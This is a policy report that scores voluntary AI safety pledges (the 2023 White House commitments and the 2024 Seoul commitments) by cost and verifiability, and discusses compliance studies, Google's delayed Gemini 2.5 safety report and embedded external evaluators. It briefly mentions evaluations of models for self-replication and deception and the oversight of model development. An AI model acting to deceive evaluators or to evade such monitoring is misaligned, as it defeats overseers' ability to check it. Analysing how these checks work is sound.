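In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even if the countries never cooperated again after a violation, no cut of more than 37.19 percent would hold. The figures depend on the payoffs Downs and colleagues chose, but the pattern applies wherever cheating becomes more tempting as an agreement deepens.

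AI pledges carry no formal penalty, so a company weighs the cost of keeping its promise against informal losses, such as damage to its reputation. Suppose breaking the $3 million testing pledge would cost the company about $1 million in lost goodwill. The company would keep the promise in the more likely case, where doing so takes $0.5 million of extra spending, and break it in the other, where it takes $2 million. It would therefore keep its promise 70 percent of the time, but the pledge would add only $0.35 million of testing on average, compared with $0.95 million if the company always kept it.

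Companies keep expensive promises when breaking them costs more. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and almost all owners complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, and Downs and colleagues cited an estimate that one day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. It also helped that violations were easier to detect, since an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

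### What makes effective cost hard to estimate

**Companies help write their own pledges.** PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) described the July 2023 safeguards as "brokered" by the Biden administration, a further hint that the companies had some say in the text and could steer it toward what they already did. Without evidence that a pledge changed a company's behavior, an analyst should expect its effective cost to be low.

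**Companies may act early.** If a developer learns in May what it will have to promise in July and starts at once, its practice when it signs will already include part of the pledge's effect. Governments may likewise have made some of the early CFC cuts because they expected a treaty. A baseline from before the talks began avoids this problem, but the earlier the baseline, the more other things will have changed since.

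A pledge could also save its signatories money if it prevents a stricter law. King and Lenox noted that a few bad performers can get a whole industry regulated, which gives companies a reason to regulate themselves first. Analysts can seldom tell whether such a law would have passed without the pledge, so it is more practical to assume that existing law would have stayed the same and to record any credible threat of regulation separately.

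**Companies keep their budgets secret.** Outsiders rarely know what a developer spends on a particular safety test, let alone what it had planned to spend. They can look for indirect evidence in job advertisements, published test results and earlier policies. The progress reports that Wang and colleagues recommended would help, since they were meant to clarify whether a pledge had changed what companies did. But a company might exaggerate the change to make its pledge look meaningful, or play it down to suggest it had always been careful.

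### A scale for effective cost

There is usually too little financial data to support a precise dollar figure, so the scale describes the kind of change a provision requires.

| Score | What the provision requires beyond the baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the company already did this or firmly planned to, and had no likely reason to stop |
| 1 | Minor extra work, such as writing up existing practice, or giving up a plausible later retreat |
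| 2 | New work that the company can absorb without straining its budget or delaying a product |
| 3 | A large expense for a company of its size, or a significant delay or restriction on a product |
| 4 | Giving up a major product, or a loss of similar size |

Coders should score each provision separately for each company, because $1 million is trivial for Google but could be a serious expense for a start-up. They should estimate the cost of the cheapest way to comply with the provision's text. They should name the baseline method they used and, if other methods produce different scores, give a range, such as 1 to 2.

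A pledge that depends on a trigger needs two scores, one for its expected cost and one for its cost if the trigger occurs. The hypothetical pledge to halt would score about 2 for a large developer, based on an expected cost of $10 million, but 4 if the trigger occurred. Reporting only the 4 would make the pledge look far deeper than it is, but leaving it out would hide how strong the temptation to break the pledge could become.

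## What did the two pledges add to what companies were already doing?

When OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023, it had already done much of what they called for. Four months earlier, it had released GPT-4 after months of outside testing, with a long public account of the model's risks. Most other signatories left less documentation of their earlier practices. The Seoul pledge is easier to study because it mainly required companies to publish a document, and outsiders can check when each company did so.

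### Practice before July 2023

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually worked with more than 50. Their fields included biological, chemical and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and fairness. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. The White House commitment on red-teaming lists nearly the same risks.

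The outside experts cost OpenAI little. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Fifty experts at that rate would cost $50,000 to $200,000, not counting OpenAI's own staff, computing, and any revenue lost by delaying the release. OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting the model. The commitment sets no minimum amount of testing, so the company could have cut its testing sharply after July 2023 and still kept the promise.

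OpenAI also had public documentation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came out in March with the system card attached, and together they discuss the model's limitations, risks such as bias and disinformation, and what OpenAI had done to reduce them. The pledge may have mattered more for committing OpenAI to keep publishing this information than for adding to it. When Wang and colleagues checked OpenAI's flagship model at the end of 2024, they did not credit the company with reporting the model's limitations or suitable uses. If they were right, OpenAI did less than it had before the pledge, so the pledge set a real requirement even though it asked for nothing new.

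OpenAI had opened a bug bounty program in April 2023. It paid for reports of ordinary security flaws, but not for reports of prompts that made a model misbehave. The commitment lets a company add its AI systems to an existing program, so on a loose reading OpenAI had already kept it. Google and Microsoft began paying for reports of flaws specific to their AI products in October 2023, three months after they signed.

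Companies show the clearest signs of change on the marking commitment. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a technical standard for recording where an image or recording came from. Adobe and Microsoft helped to found it in 2021, well before either signed. Wang and colleagues found that six of the eight signatories that make image or audio models sat on its steering committee by the end of 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all joined that year. The pledge may have encouraged them, but major elections that year and the EU's coming rules on labelling AI content gave them other reasons to join.

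For most of the other companies, the evidence about earlier practice is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that the July 2023 signatories outscored those that joined in September, and suggested that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The July group also had slightly longer to publish evidence. But if that explanation about business practices is right, the pledge was shallowest for the companies that signed first, which were also the ones able to influence its text.

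### What changed afterwards

Five days after signing, four of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up the Frontier Model Forum, which shares safety practices across the industry. Ee and O'Brien thought this made the commitments more credible. The four rivals had probably been planning the forum before they signed, since five days is little time to organize such a body. If the talks with the White House prompted the plan, the forum is an early effect of the pledge. Otherwise, the four promised to establish or join a forum that they were already building. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and Inflection had not joined by the end of that year.

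OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments. This was new, since the institute didn't exist in July 2023. It also went well beyond a promise to "work toward" sharing information, so it is evidence of what the two companies chose to do, but little evidence of the pledge's depth. By then the government was also applying separate pressure through an October 2023 executive order, in which President Biden required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

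The companies have given few accounts of their own. On the pledge's first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarize the replies as containing evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. OpenAI, at least, already had an established red-teaming practice before it signed. A list of what a company has done since signing doesn't show what it would have done anyway.

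Several observers suspected in 2023 that the pledge mostly restated what companies were already doing. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged the commitments relatively easy to fulfil, except for watermarking, and thought companies might already be following most of them. That fits the C2PA record fairly well. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that companies already tested their models before release and published some information about them. It questioned whether the pledge would make them disclose more than they wanted to.

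Tech Brew (2023) interviewed two academics, Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, neither of whom expected much from the commitments. Bender suspected that the White House wanted to look active while a split Congress kept it from doing more. Six days later, Nonnecke (2023) was more hopeful in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, though she granted that critics could easily call the commitments weak, vague and late. Her article doesn't necessarily contradict her interview, because a pledge can be politically important without changing what its signatories do.

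Companies may also have disclosed information to attract customers. Every signatory reported its model's capabilities, but Wang and colleagues noted that market forces clearly encourage this. A company has to explain what its product can do in order to sell it. It has little commercial reason to publish the product's failures, so reporting on limitations is a better place to look for an effect of the pledge.

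### Effective cost of the White House commitments

The baseline for the scores below is what each company was already doing when it signed, and the scores assume that each company chooses the least demanding way to comply. High confidence means that public documents from before the signing show the practice, or that the pledge's wording requires almost nothing. Medium means the evidence is indirect, and low means the score is little more than a guess based on the company's size and business. No second coder has checked the scores.

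| Commitment | Where it cost least | Where it cost most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0–1: OpenAI | 2: a company with no outside testing | High for OpenAI, low for others |
| Information sharing | 0–1: founders of the Frontier Model Forum | 1: companies that had to join a forum | Medium |
| Model weight security | 0: a company already guarding its weights closely | 2: a company with no insider threat program | Low |
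| Third-party reporting of flaws | 0–1: OpenAI | 1–2: a company with no bounty program | Medium |
| Marking of AI-made content | 0: Anthropic and Cohere | 2: Google and OpenAI | Medium |
| Public reporting | 1: OpenAI | 1–2: a company that published little | Medium |
| Societal risk research | 0: a company with an existing safety team | 0–1: a company without one | Medium |
| Use of AI for major social problems | 0: a company already funding such work | 0–1: a company not yet doing so | High |

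The work needed to keep a promise can depend heavily on the signatory, as it does with marking. Anthropic and Cohere could keep that promise by doing nothing, because they make no image or audio generators. Google and OpenAI had to build marking into products used by millions of people.

Because of the scope clause, a pledge could also require nothing of a company. Under the July text, Inflection would score 0 for red-teaming until its models overtook those of its rivals.

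Weight security is the hardest commitment to score. Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep competitors from stealing their main asset, which suggests that the commitment added little to what they were already doing. But few companies describe their security in public. A start-up in a hurry may have protected its weights badly, in which case an insider threat program could have been a real addition.

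### Who published a safety framework, and when

METR, which evaluates frontier models, dates the first published safety framework to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). On the day companies signed the Seoul pledge, Stein-Perlman summed up the usual view in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) as "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google have safety plans and other companies don't."

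| First framework | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge | Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025, around the French summit | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| By December 2025 | Cohere, Nvidia |
| None by December 2025 | 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

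The duty to publish added almost nothing for Anthropic and OpenAI. It required nothing new from Magic, which had published its policy about seven months before it signed. The effect on Google DeepMind is less certain, because it released its framework so close to the summit that the coming pledge could have sped up the release. If it did, the company's practice on the day it signed already reflected part of the pledge's effect.

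Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when they signed. By December 2025, seven of those had published one and six had not.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of the non-publishers, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework. An earlier table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) had listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. That entry was probably a mistake, because METR's list a month later did not include the framework and the 2026 index reversed the entry. The index doesn't grade the other six non-publishers, so METR's list is the latest evidence for them.

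Mistral received a failing overall grade. It told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework while releasing the weights of its leading models.

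### What the timing supports

Five companies published close to the deadline, which The Midas Project (2025) put at 10 February 2025. Wildeford wrote from Paris that week, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that the flurry of announcements suggested companies took their commitments seriously. The timing is good evidence that the pledge affected when they published, since no law yet required them to publish a framework and five companies in different businesses were unlikely to finish at once by coincidence.

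The evidence is weaker that companies would never have published frameworks without the pledges, because regulation might have led them to do so anyway. The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and companies had been following drafts of its Code of Practice since November 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required safety protocols from developers of the largest models, but a cautious company might have expected a similar bill to succeed. A similar bill, SB 53, did become law, and it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since 1 January 2026, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. New York passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

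For a large developer covered by SB 53, the pledge may therefore have brought publication forward by less than a year. The voluntary frameworks could also have made the law easier to pass, by showing legislators that companies could write them. Wildeford describes this as a normal route to regulation, in which companies show that a practice works and governments then make it law. If that happened here, the pledge had a larger effect than its text required, though that effect would not count as depth.

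Later updates are even harder to credit to the Seoul pledge. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their frameworks in the spring of 2026, and the Future of Life Institute links the industry's fuller frameworks to upcoming American and European compliance deadlines.

The pledge probably worked partly through reputation. Its deadline coincided with a summit attended by many ministers and journalists, where a company without a framework risked embarrassment. But eight signatories apparently accepted that risk for at least ten months, or didn't think anyone would notice.

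Signing the pledge made no visible difference to whether Chinese companies published a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.ai, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published one by December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed. The pledge looks more effective when those two companies are compared with all twenty signatories, twelve of which had published, but that group includes eleven American companies, nine of which had published. Nationality doesn't explain everything, since Naver published and Samsung did not, though both are South Korean, and in the United Arab Emirates G42 published and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

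DeepSeek and Alibaba are also an imperfect comparison group. Zhang and colleagues report that both signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and test them throughout their life. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the evaluations. A company can evidently do some of the work a framework describes without having a public one.

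The reverse is also possible, and publication dates can't rule it out. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 table listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's survey response. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey, and the institute changed the entry to "in progress". xAI's practice may have slipped, but it is at least as likely that the earlier rating reflected what xAI had said about itself.

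### Effective cost of the Seoul commitments

These scores all measure the pledges against what companies were already doing when they signed. They leave out later laws such as SB 53, which would now reduce the burden added by a pledge to publish to 0 for any company it covers.

| Provision | Company with a framework before signing | Company without one | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 0–1 | 1–2 | Medium |
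| Implement current best practices | 0–1 | 0–1 if it had signed the White House pledge, 1–2 if not | Low |
| Assess risks before deployment | 0–1 | 1–2 | Low |
| Assign roles and sufficient resources | 0–1 | 1–2 | Low |
| Continually invest in better methods | 0 | 0–1 | Medium |
| Explain the role of outsiders | 1 | 1 | High |
| Halt a model: expected cost | 0–1 | 0–1 | Low |
| Halt a model: cost if it happens | 3–4 | 3–4 | Low |

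Publishing a first framework scores 1 or 2, depending on what else the company had in place. Microsoft scores 1 because it already tested its models and employed people to manage their risks, so it could largely write up existing work. A company that had never decided which capabilities it would consider dangerous scores 2 because it had to choose thresholds and work out how to test for them, though a large company could easily afford this. A score of 3 would have required delaying a product, and none of the frameworks made that necessary.

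A pledge scores 0 only if the company had no likely reason to stop what it was already doing. This is hard to assume. Wildeford's example is Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons and removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition. A company could drop its safety framework too, so a promise to keep one had some value even for companies that already had one.

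The promise to halt is the only provision that could force a company to give up a major product. In July 2026, Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic had turned several such commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. Axios also noted that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so "weakened" is partly the institute's judgement.

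The four companies softened their promises as their models grew much more capable. They had little need to do so while dangerous capabilities were far off, which suggests they had begun to see a unilateral pause as a real sacrifice, though they may have changed their minds about what makes a good safety policy. The Seoul text lets a company raise its thresholds if it publishes its reasons, so the easiest way to keep the pledge was to revise the framework before it required a halt.

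## Can outsiders check whether each provision was kept?

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. Hardly anyone outside a company can check who has access to its model weights. Verifiability, the last of the five measures, records how far an outsider could get:

| Score | How an outsider could find out whether the company kept the provision |
|---|---|
| 4 | Anyone can test it directly |
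| 3 | Public documents settle it |
| 2 | A trusted party with access to the company can check |
| 1 | There is only the company's word |
| 0 | There is no way to tell |

A provision should earn a 2 only if an outside party already has the access it needs and is free to say what it found. If coders counted auditors who might gain access later, nearly every provision would reach 2. A company's account of its own conduct earns a 1, however long and detailed. It earns a 3 only if the company had promised to publish that document, or if someone else can confirm what it says.

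The scores below apply to a typical signatory in late 2026. Like the earlier scores, they are based on this reference's unchecked reading of each central promise.

| Provision | Score | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| **White House** | | |
| Red-teaming | 1 | The company's account of its tests |
| Information sharing | 1 | Membership of a forum, but not what the members share |
| Model weight security | 1 | General descriptions of security |
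| Third-party reporting of flaws | 3 | The terms of a bounty or contest |
| Marking of AI-made content | 4 | Marks in images and audio that anyone can generate |
| Public reporting | 3 | The report and its date |
| Societal risk research | 0 | Nothing that would settle whether a team is "empowered" |
| Use of AI for major social problems | 3 | Grants and projects that recipients can confirm |
| **Seoul** | | |
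| Publish a safety framework | 3 | The framework and its date |
| Explain changes of approach | 3 | Differences between published versions |
| I. Risk assessment | 1 | The company's statement that it assessed the risks |
| II. Thresholds | 3 | The thresholds in the framework |
| III. Safeguards | 3 | The description in the framework |
| IV. Halting a model | 1 | Whether a model is on sale, but not what the company concluded about it |
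| V. Investment | 1 | Whatever research and spending the company announces |
| VI. Internal governance | 1 | Job titles, but not whether resources are sufficient |
| VII. Public transparency | 1 | What the company published, but not whether the exception covers the rest |
| VIII. Role of outsiders | 3 | The explanation, if the company makes it public |

Marking generated content is the only promise anyone can test directly. A user can generate a picture and look for the mark, as long as the company supplies the detection tool the pledge also calls for. Adobe, for example, has a public tool that reads provenance data.

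Most of the provisions that scored 3 are promises to publish or describe something, and most of those that scored 1 are promises about conduct. A single test can involve both kinds of promise. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, records that Google DeepMind used an internal dataset to test its model Gemini 2.5 Pro for deceptive behavior and concluded that the model had not reached the relevant threshold. Outsiders can read the conclusion, but they can't repeat the test without the dataset.

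The promise to halt may be the most expensive in either pledge, and it is also among the hardest to check. It is more like the old limits on discharging oil at sea, which a crew could break without being seen, than the later rule on ballast tanks, which was easier to check.

Leaks occasionally show what happened inside a company. In 2024, Transformer cited a Washington Post report in which a whistleblower said OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even when companies claim to have tested comprehensively, "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming". Leaks shouldn't raise a verifiability score, because outsiders can't rely on them happening.

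### What sixteen companies had disclosed

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to check whether companies kept the White House pledge. A company earned a point on each of the study's 30 indicators if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

The researchers read model cards, policies, technical reports and blog posts, then used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

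| Company | Points out of 30 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0 |
| Google | 23 | 76.7 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3 |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 66.7 |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50.0 |
| Palantir | 14 | 46.7 |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3 |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40.0 |
| Adobe, Inflection AI, Stability AI | 11 | 36.7 |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3 |

Apple's score is partly due to timing, since it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent, and the September group averaged 44.6 percent.

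The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Membership earned points on two of the information-sharing indicators, but those two points out of 30 explain only a small part of the gap.

Versions of the study by Wang and colleagues give different averages. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a mean of 52 percent, while another version gives 53 percent. Both abstracts put the average for model weight security at 17 percent, but the body of the second version puts it at 22.9 percent.

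The whole discrepancy in weight security comes from Palantir. The score table gives it all three points for weight security, but the text lists it among eleven companies with none. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9 percent) if Palantir's three are counted, and 8 (16.7 percent) if they are not. The figures here come from the score table, whose entries add up to 256 of 480 points, or 53.3 percent. But 16.7 percent may be the better figure for weight security if Palantir's points are a mistake.

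### Reading a zero, and reading full marks

Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them if it disclosed nothing about them. The average score for each commitment is therefore easier to interpret alongside its verifiability score.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average (percent) | Verifiability |
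|---|---|---|---|
| Marking of AI-made content | 4 | 92 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64 | 3 |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 55 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53 | 1 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35 | 1 |
| Use of AI for major social problems | 3 | 35 | 3 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34 | 3 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23 | 1 |

Third-party reporting and weight security both have low average scores, but probably for different reasons. A bug bounty attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has a strong reason to publicize it. Most of the eight companies that scored zero on third-party reporting therefore probably had no such program for their AI systems. Companies have much less reason to publicize how they monitor their own staff, so a company that scored zero for an insider threat program could easily have one it hasn't disclosed.

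A zero can be weak evidence of a breach, as Amazon's score for external red-teaming shows. Wang and colleagues gave the company no point because they found no relevant evidence, although another entry in their table notes that Amazon had reported using external red-teaming. Four weeks after the cut-off, Amazon finally answered the Brennan Center's request for an account of its commitments. Schrantz (2025), writing for the company, said it had worked with other firms on methods for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though this is only Amazon's own account.

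Google's reply to the same request was longer, but its claims about weight security were no easier to check. Google said it developed, trained and stored its models within its own infrastructure, where it could apply its security framework. It also described a new industry coalition on AI security, but did not say who could access the weights or whether it had an insider threat program.

Some full scores are just as uninformative. Eight of the 16 companies made no image or audio models, so Wang and colleagues by default gave each of them all four points for marking. The eight that did averaged about 84 percent, which is still the highest for any commitment.

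All 16 companies also got a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group. Joining satisfied the wording of the pledge, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to share non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the separate point for sharing with government. Excluding the default points for marking and the forum point lowers the overall mean from 53 to 48 percent, by this reference's calculation.

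Wang and colleagues sometimes denied companies credit they had claimed. Meta counted its published model documentation as information sharing, but the researchers required something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying whether it covered AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken to meet them. Such a page helps outsiders find and compare a company's claims but doesn't help them verify those claims.

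### What the coders' disagreements show

Wang and colleagues described their two coders' initial agreement of 75.6 percent as substantial, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, indicates weaker agreement.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder awards a point. If both awarded points at the rate in the final scores, 53.3 percent, they would both say yes by chance 28.4 percent of the time (0.533²) and both say no 21.8 percent of the time (0.467²). Chance agreement is then 50.2 percent:

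kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

This kappa is this report's own estimate. It assumes that the two coders first awarded points at the final rate, but their initial rates could have differed. The result isn't very sensitive to that assumption. If both had awarded points 65 percent of the time, kappa would be 0.46. Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 indicates moderate agreement.

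On average, the coders disagreed about seven of each company's 30 indicators. The one-point gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are therefore too small to support a ranking, though the gap between OpenAI and Apple is not in doubt.

The result is a somewhat unclear test of the pledge's precision. Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreement both to ambiguous wording and to the uneven detail of companies' documents. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so the coders didn't work from a fixed codebook throughout. Separate kappas for each commitment would be more useful, because if imprecise wording is the problem, agreement should be much worse on "empowering trust and safety teams" than on whether a company has a bug bounty.

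### A missing report that everyone could see

In spring 2025 Google released a leading model without the safety documentation that critics thought it had promised. The dates are public, so outsiders could follow the dispute almost day by day. PauseAI, which campaigns against rapid AI development, gives most of the timeline in its briefing *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

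| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google makes Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use, with no information on safety testing |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product tells TechCrunch there is no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card that does not mention outside testers |
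| 28 April | Google adds a mention of outside testers but does not name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | Google says the UK AI Security Institute was among those that tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 |

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the model "almost certainly" fell under the White House pledge, since Google said the model led common benchmarks by meaningful margins. They also thought Google might have broken the Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders, because the company had not answered direct questions about whether government institutes had tested the model.

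That August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

The wording of the two pledges gave Google a better defense than critics allowed. Neither requires a report on the day a model is released. The White House wording requires reports for "all new significant model public releases", and Google produced one after 22 days. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text does not specify when a company must explain the role of outsiders, or to whom. PauseAI's claim that Google "explicitly violated" that paragraph therefore goes too far, though Google plainly fell short of what most readers would expect from a promise of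 transparency.

The argument that the release was only experimental is weaker, because Google was offering the model to the public for free and advertising it as better than its rivals' models. Google's policy, stated in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was to publish a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available. A company with such a policy could leave a model in "preview", and its detailed report unpublished, for months while millions of people used it.

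Outsiders could establish the delay from public documents, but without a deadline they could not show that it was a clear breach. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the agencies and other outside testers involved. Meeting the first two requests would have removed most of the ambiguity about whether the delay was a breach.

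A company can also argue that a provision doesn't cover a particular model. Nolan reported that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", because some of OpenAI's other models did better on many benchmarks. Outsiders could see that the report was missing, but whether OpenAI owed one depended on which definition of a frontier model applied.

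### Secrecy that protects security

Sometimes a company has a good reason to withhold details. A detailed account of how it protects its model weights would help someone steal them, and the full results of testing a model for biological weapons risks could help someone build such a weapon. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text makes an exception for such cases.

Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about weight security could undermine that security, but they note that each practice they looked for had been documented by at least one company. Anthropic had disclosed that it had an insider risk program and that it was introducing two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone. OpenAI and Microsoft had described secure research environments with controlled access. If these disclosures didn't endanger the companies that made them, other companies could probably disclose as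 much, since knowing that a program exists would help a thief very little.

Knowing that a program exists doesn't tell the public much, because a program can exist on paper and catch nobody. To check whether it works, someone has to examine the details privately and report only a conclusion.

### Who could look inside

Government institutes are the most obvious outsiders to do the checking. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, and Google has given models to its British counterpart. If an institute tests a company's models and can say so, that company's scores for red-teaming and risk assessment would rise to 2. But in the Gemini case, the public learned of the British institute's role from Google, five months after the release. Access to a model also doesn't let an institute see how the company guards its weights or what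 the company concluded about a threshold.

A broader audit would cover the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and continuing evaluation against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It warns that developers currently have great influence over when assessments happen, what they cover and whether they are published, and argues that auditing needs meaningful standards that companies have strong reasons to meet. The eight White House commitments would make poor standards, because an auditor can only check a company against what the text requires.

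The accord that six developers signed with President Trump in September 2026 calls for independent audits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals are no substitute for an independent auditor because, although they might enjoy exposing one another's failures, they share an interest in avoiding regulation.

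Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six companies in the accord had since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These dates make it possible to say when a company is late, which was not possible under the 2023 pledge. But outsiders can check the first date only if the companies name their auditors, and knowing that a contract was signed won't tell them what the auditor may see or publish.

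### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier companies went further and called for embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes this as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that they have clear ways to escalate problems.

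Embedding evaluators within a company is well suited to checking the provisions that outsiders find hardest to verify. An embedded evaluator could confirm that an insider threat program operates, or read what the company concluded about a model's risks before releasing it. With access to those conclusions, the evaluator could catch a company that released a model it had judged too dangerous, which outsiders cannot do now.

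Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing should go beyond the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that testing a finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo says it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the idea, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

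Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, which would suit a pledge divided into provisions.

More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on independence. It says that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. If they did not disclose their access, the public would have to rely on the company's account of how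 closely they had looked.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found that claim plausible and welcomed the choice of assessors, but argued that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September. The agreements could therefore fulfil the accord but break Altman's stronger pledge, made 17 days before it, so a coder has to record which text a company is being judged against.

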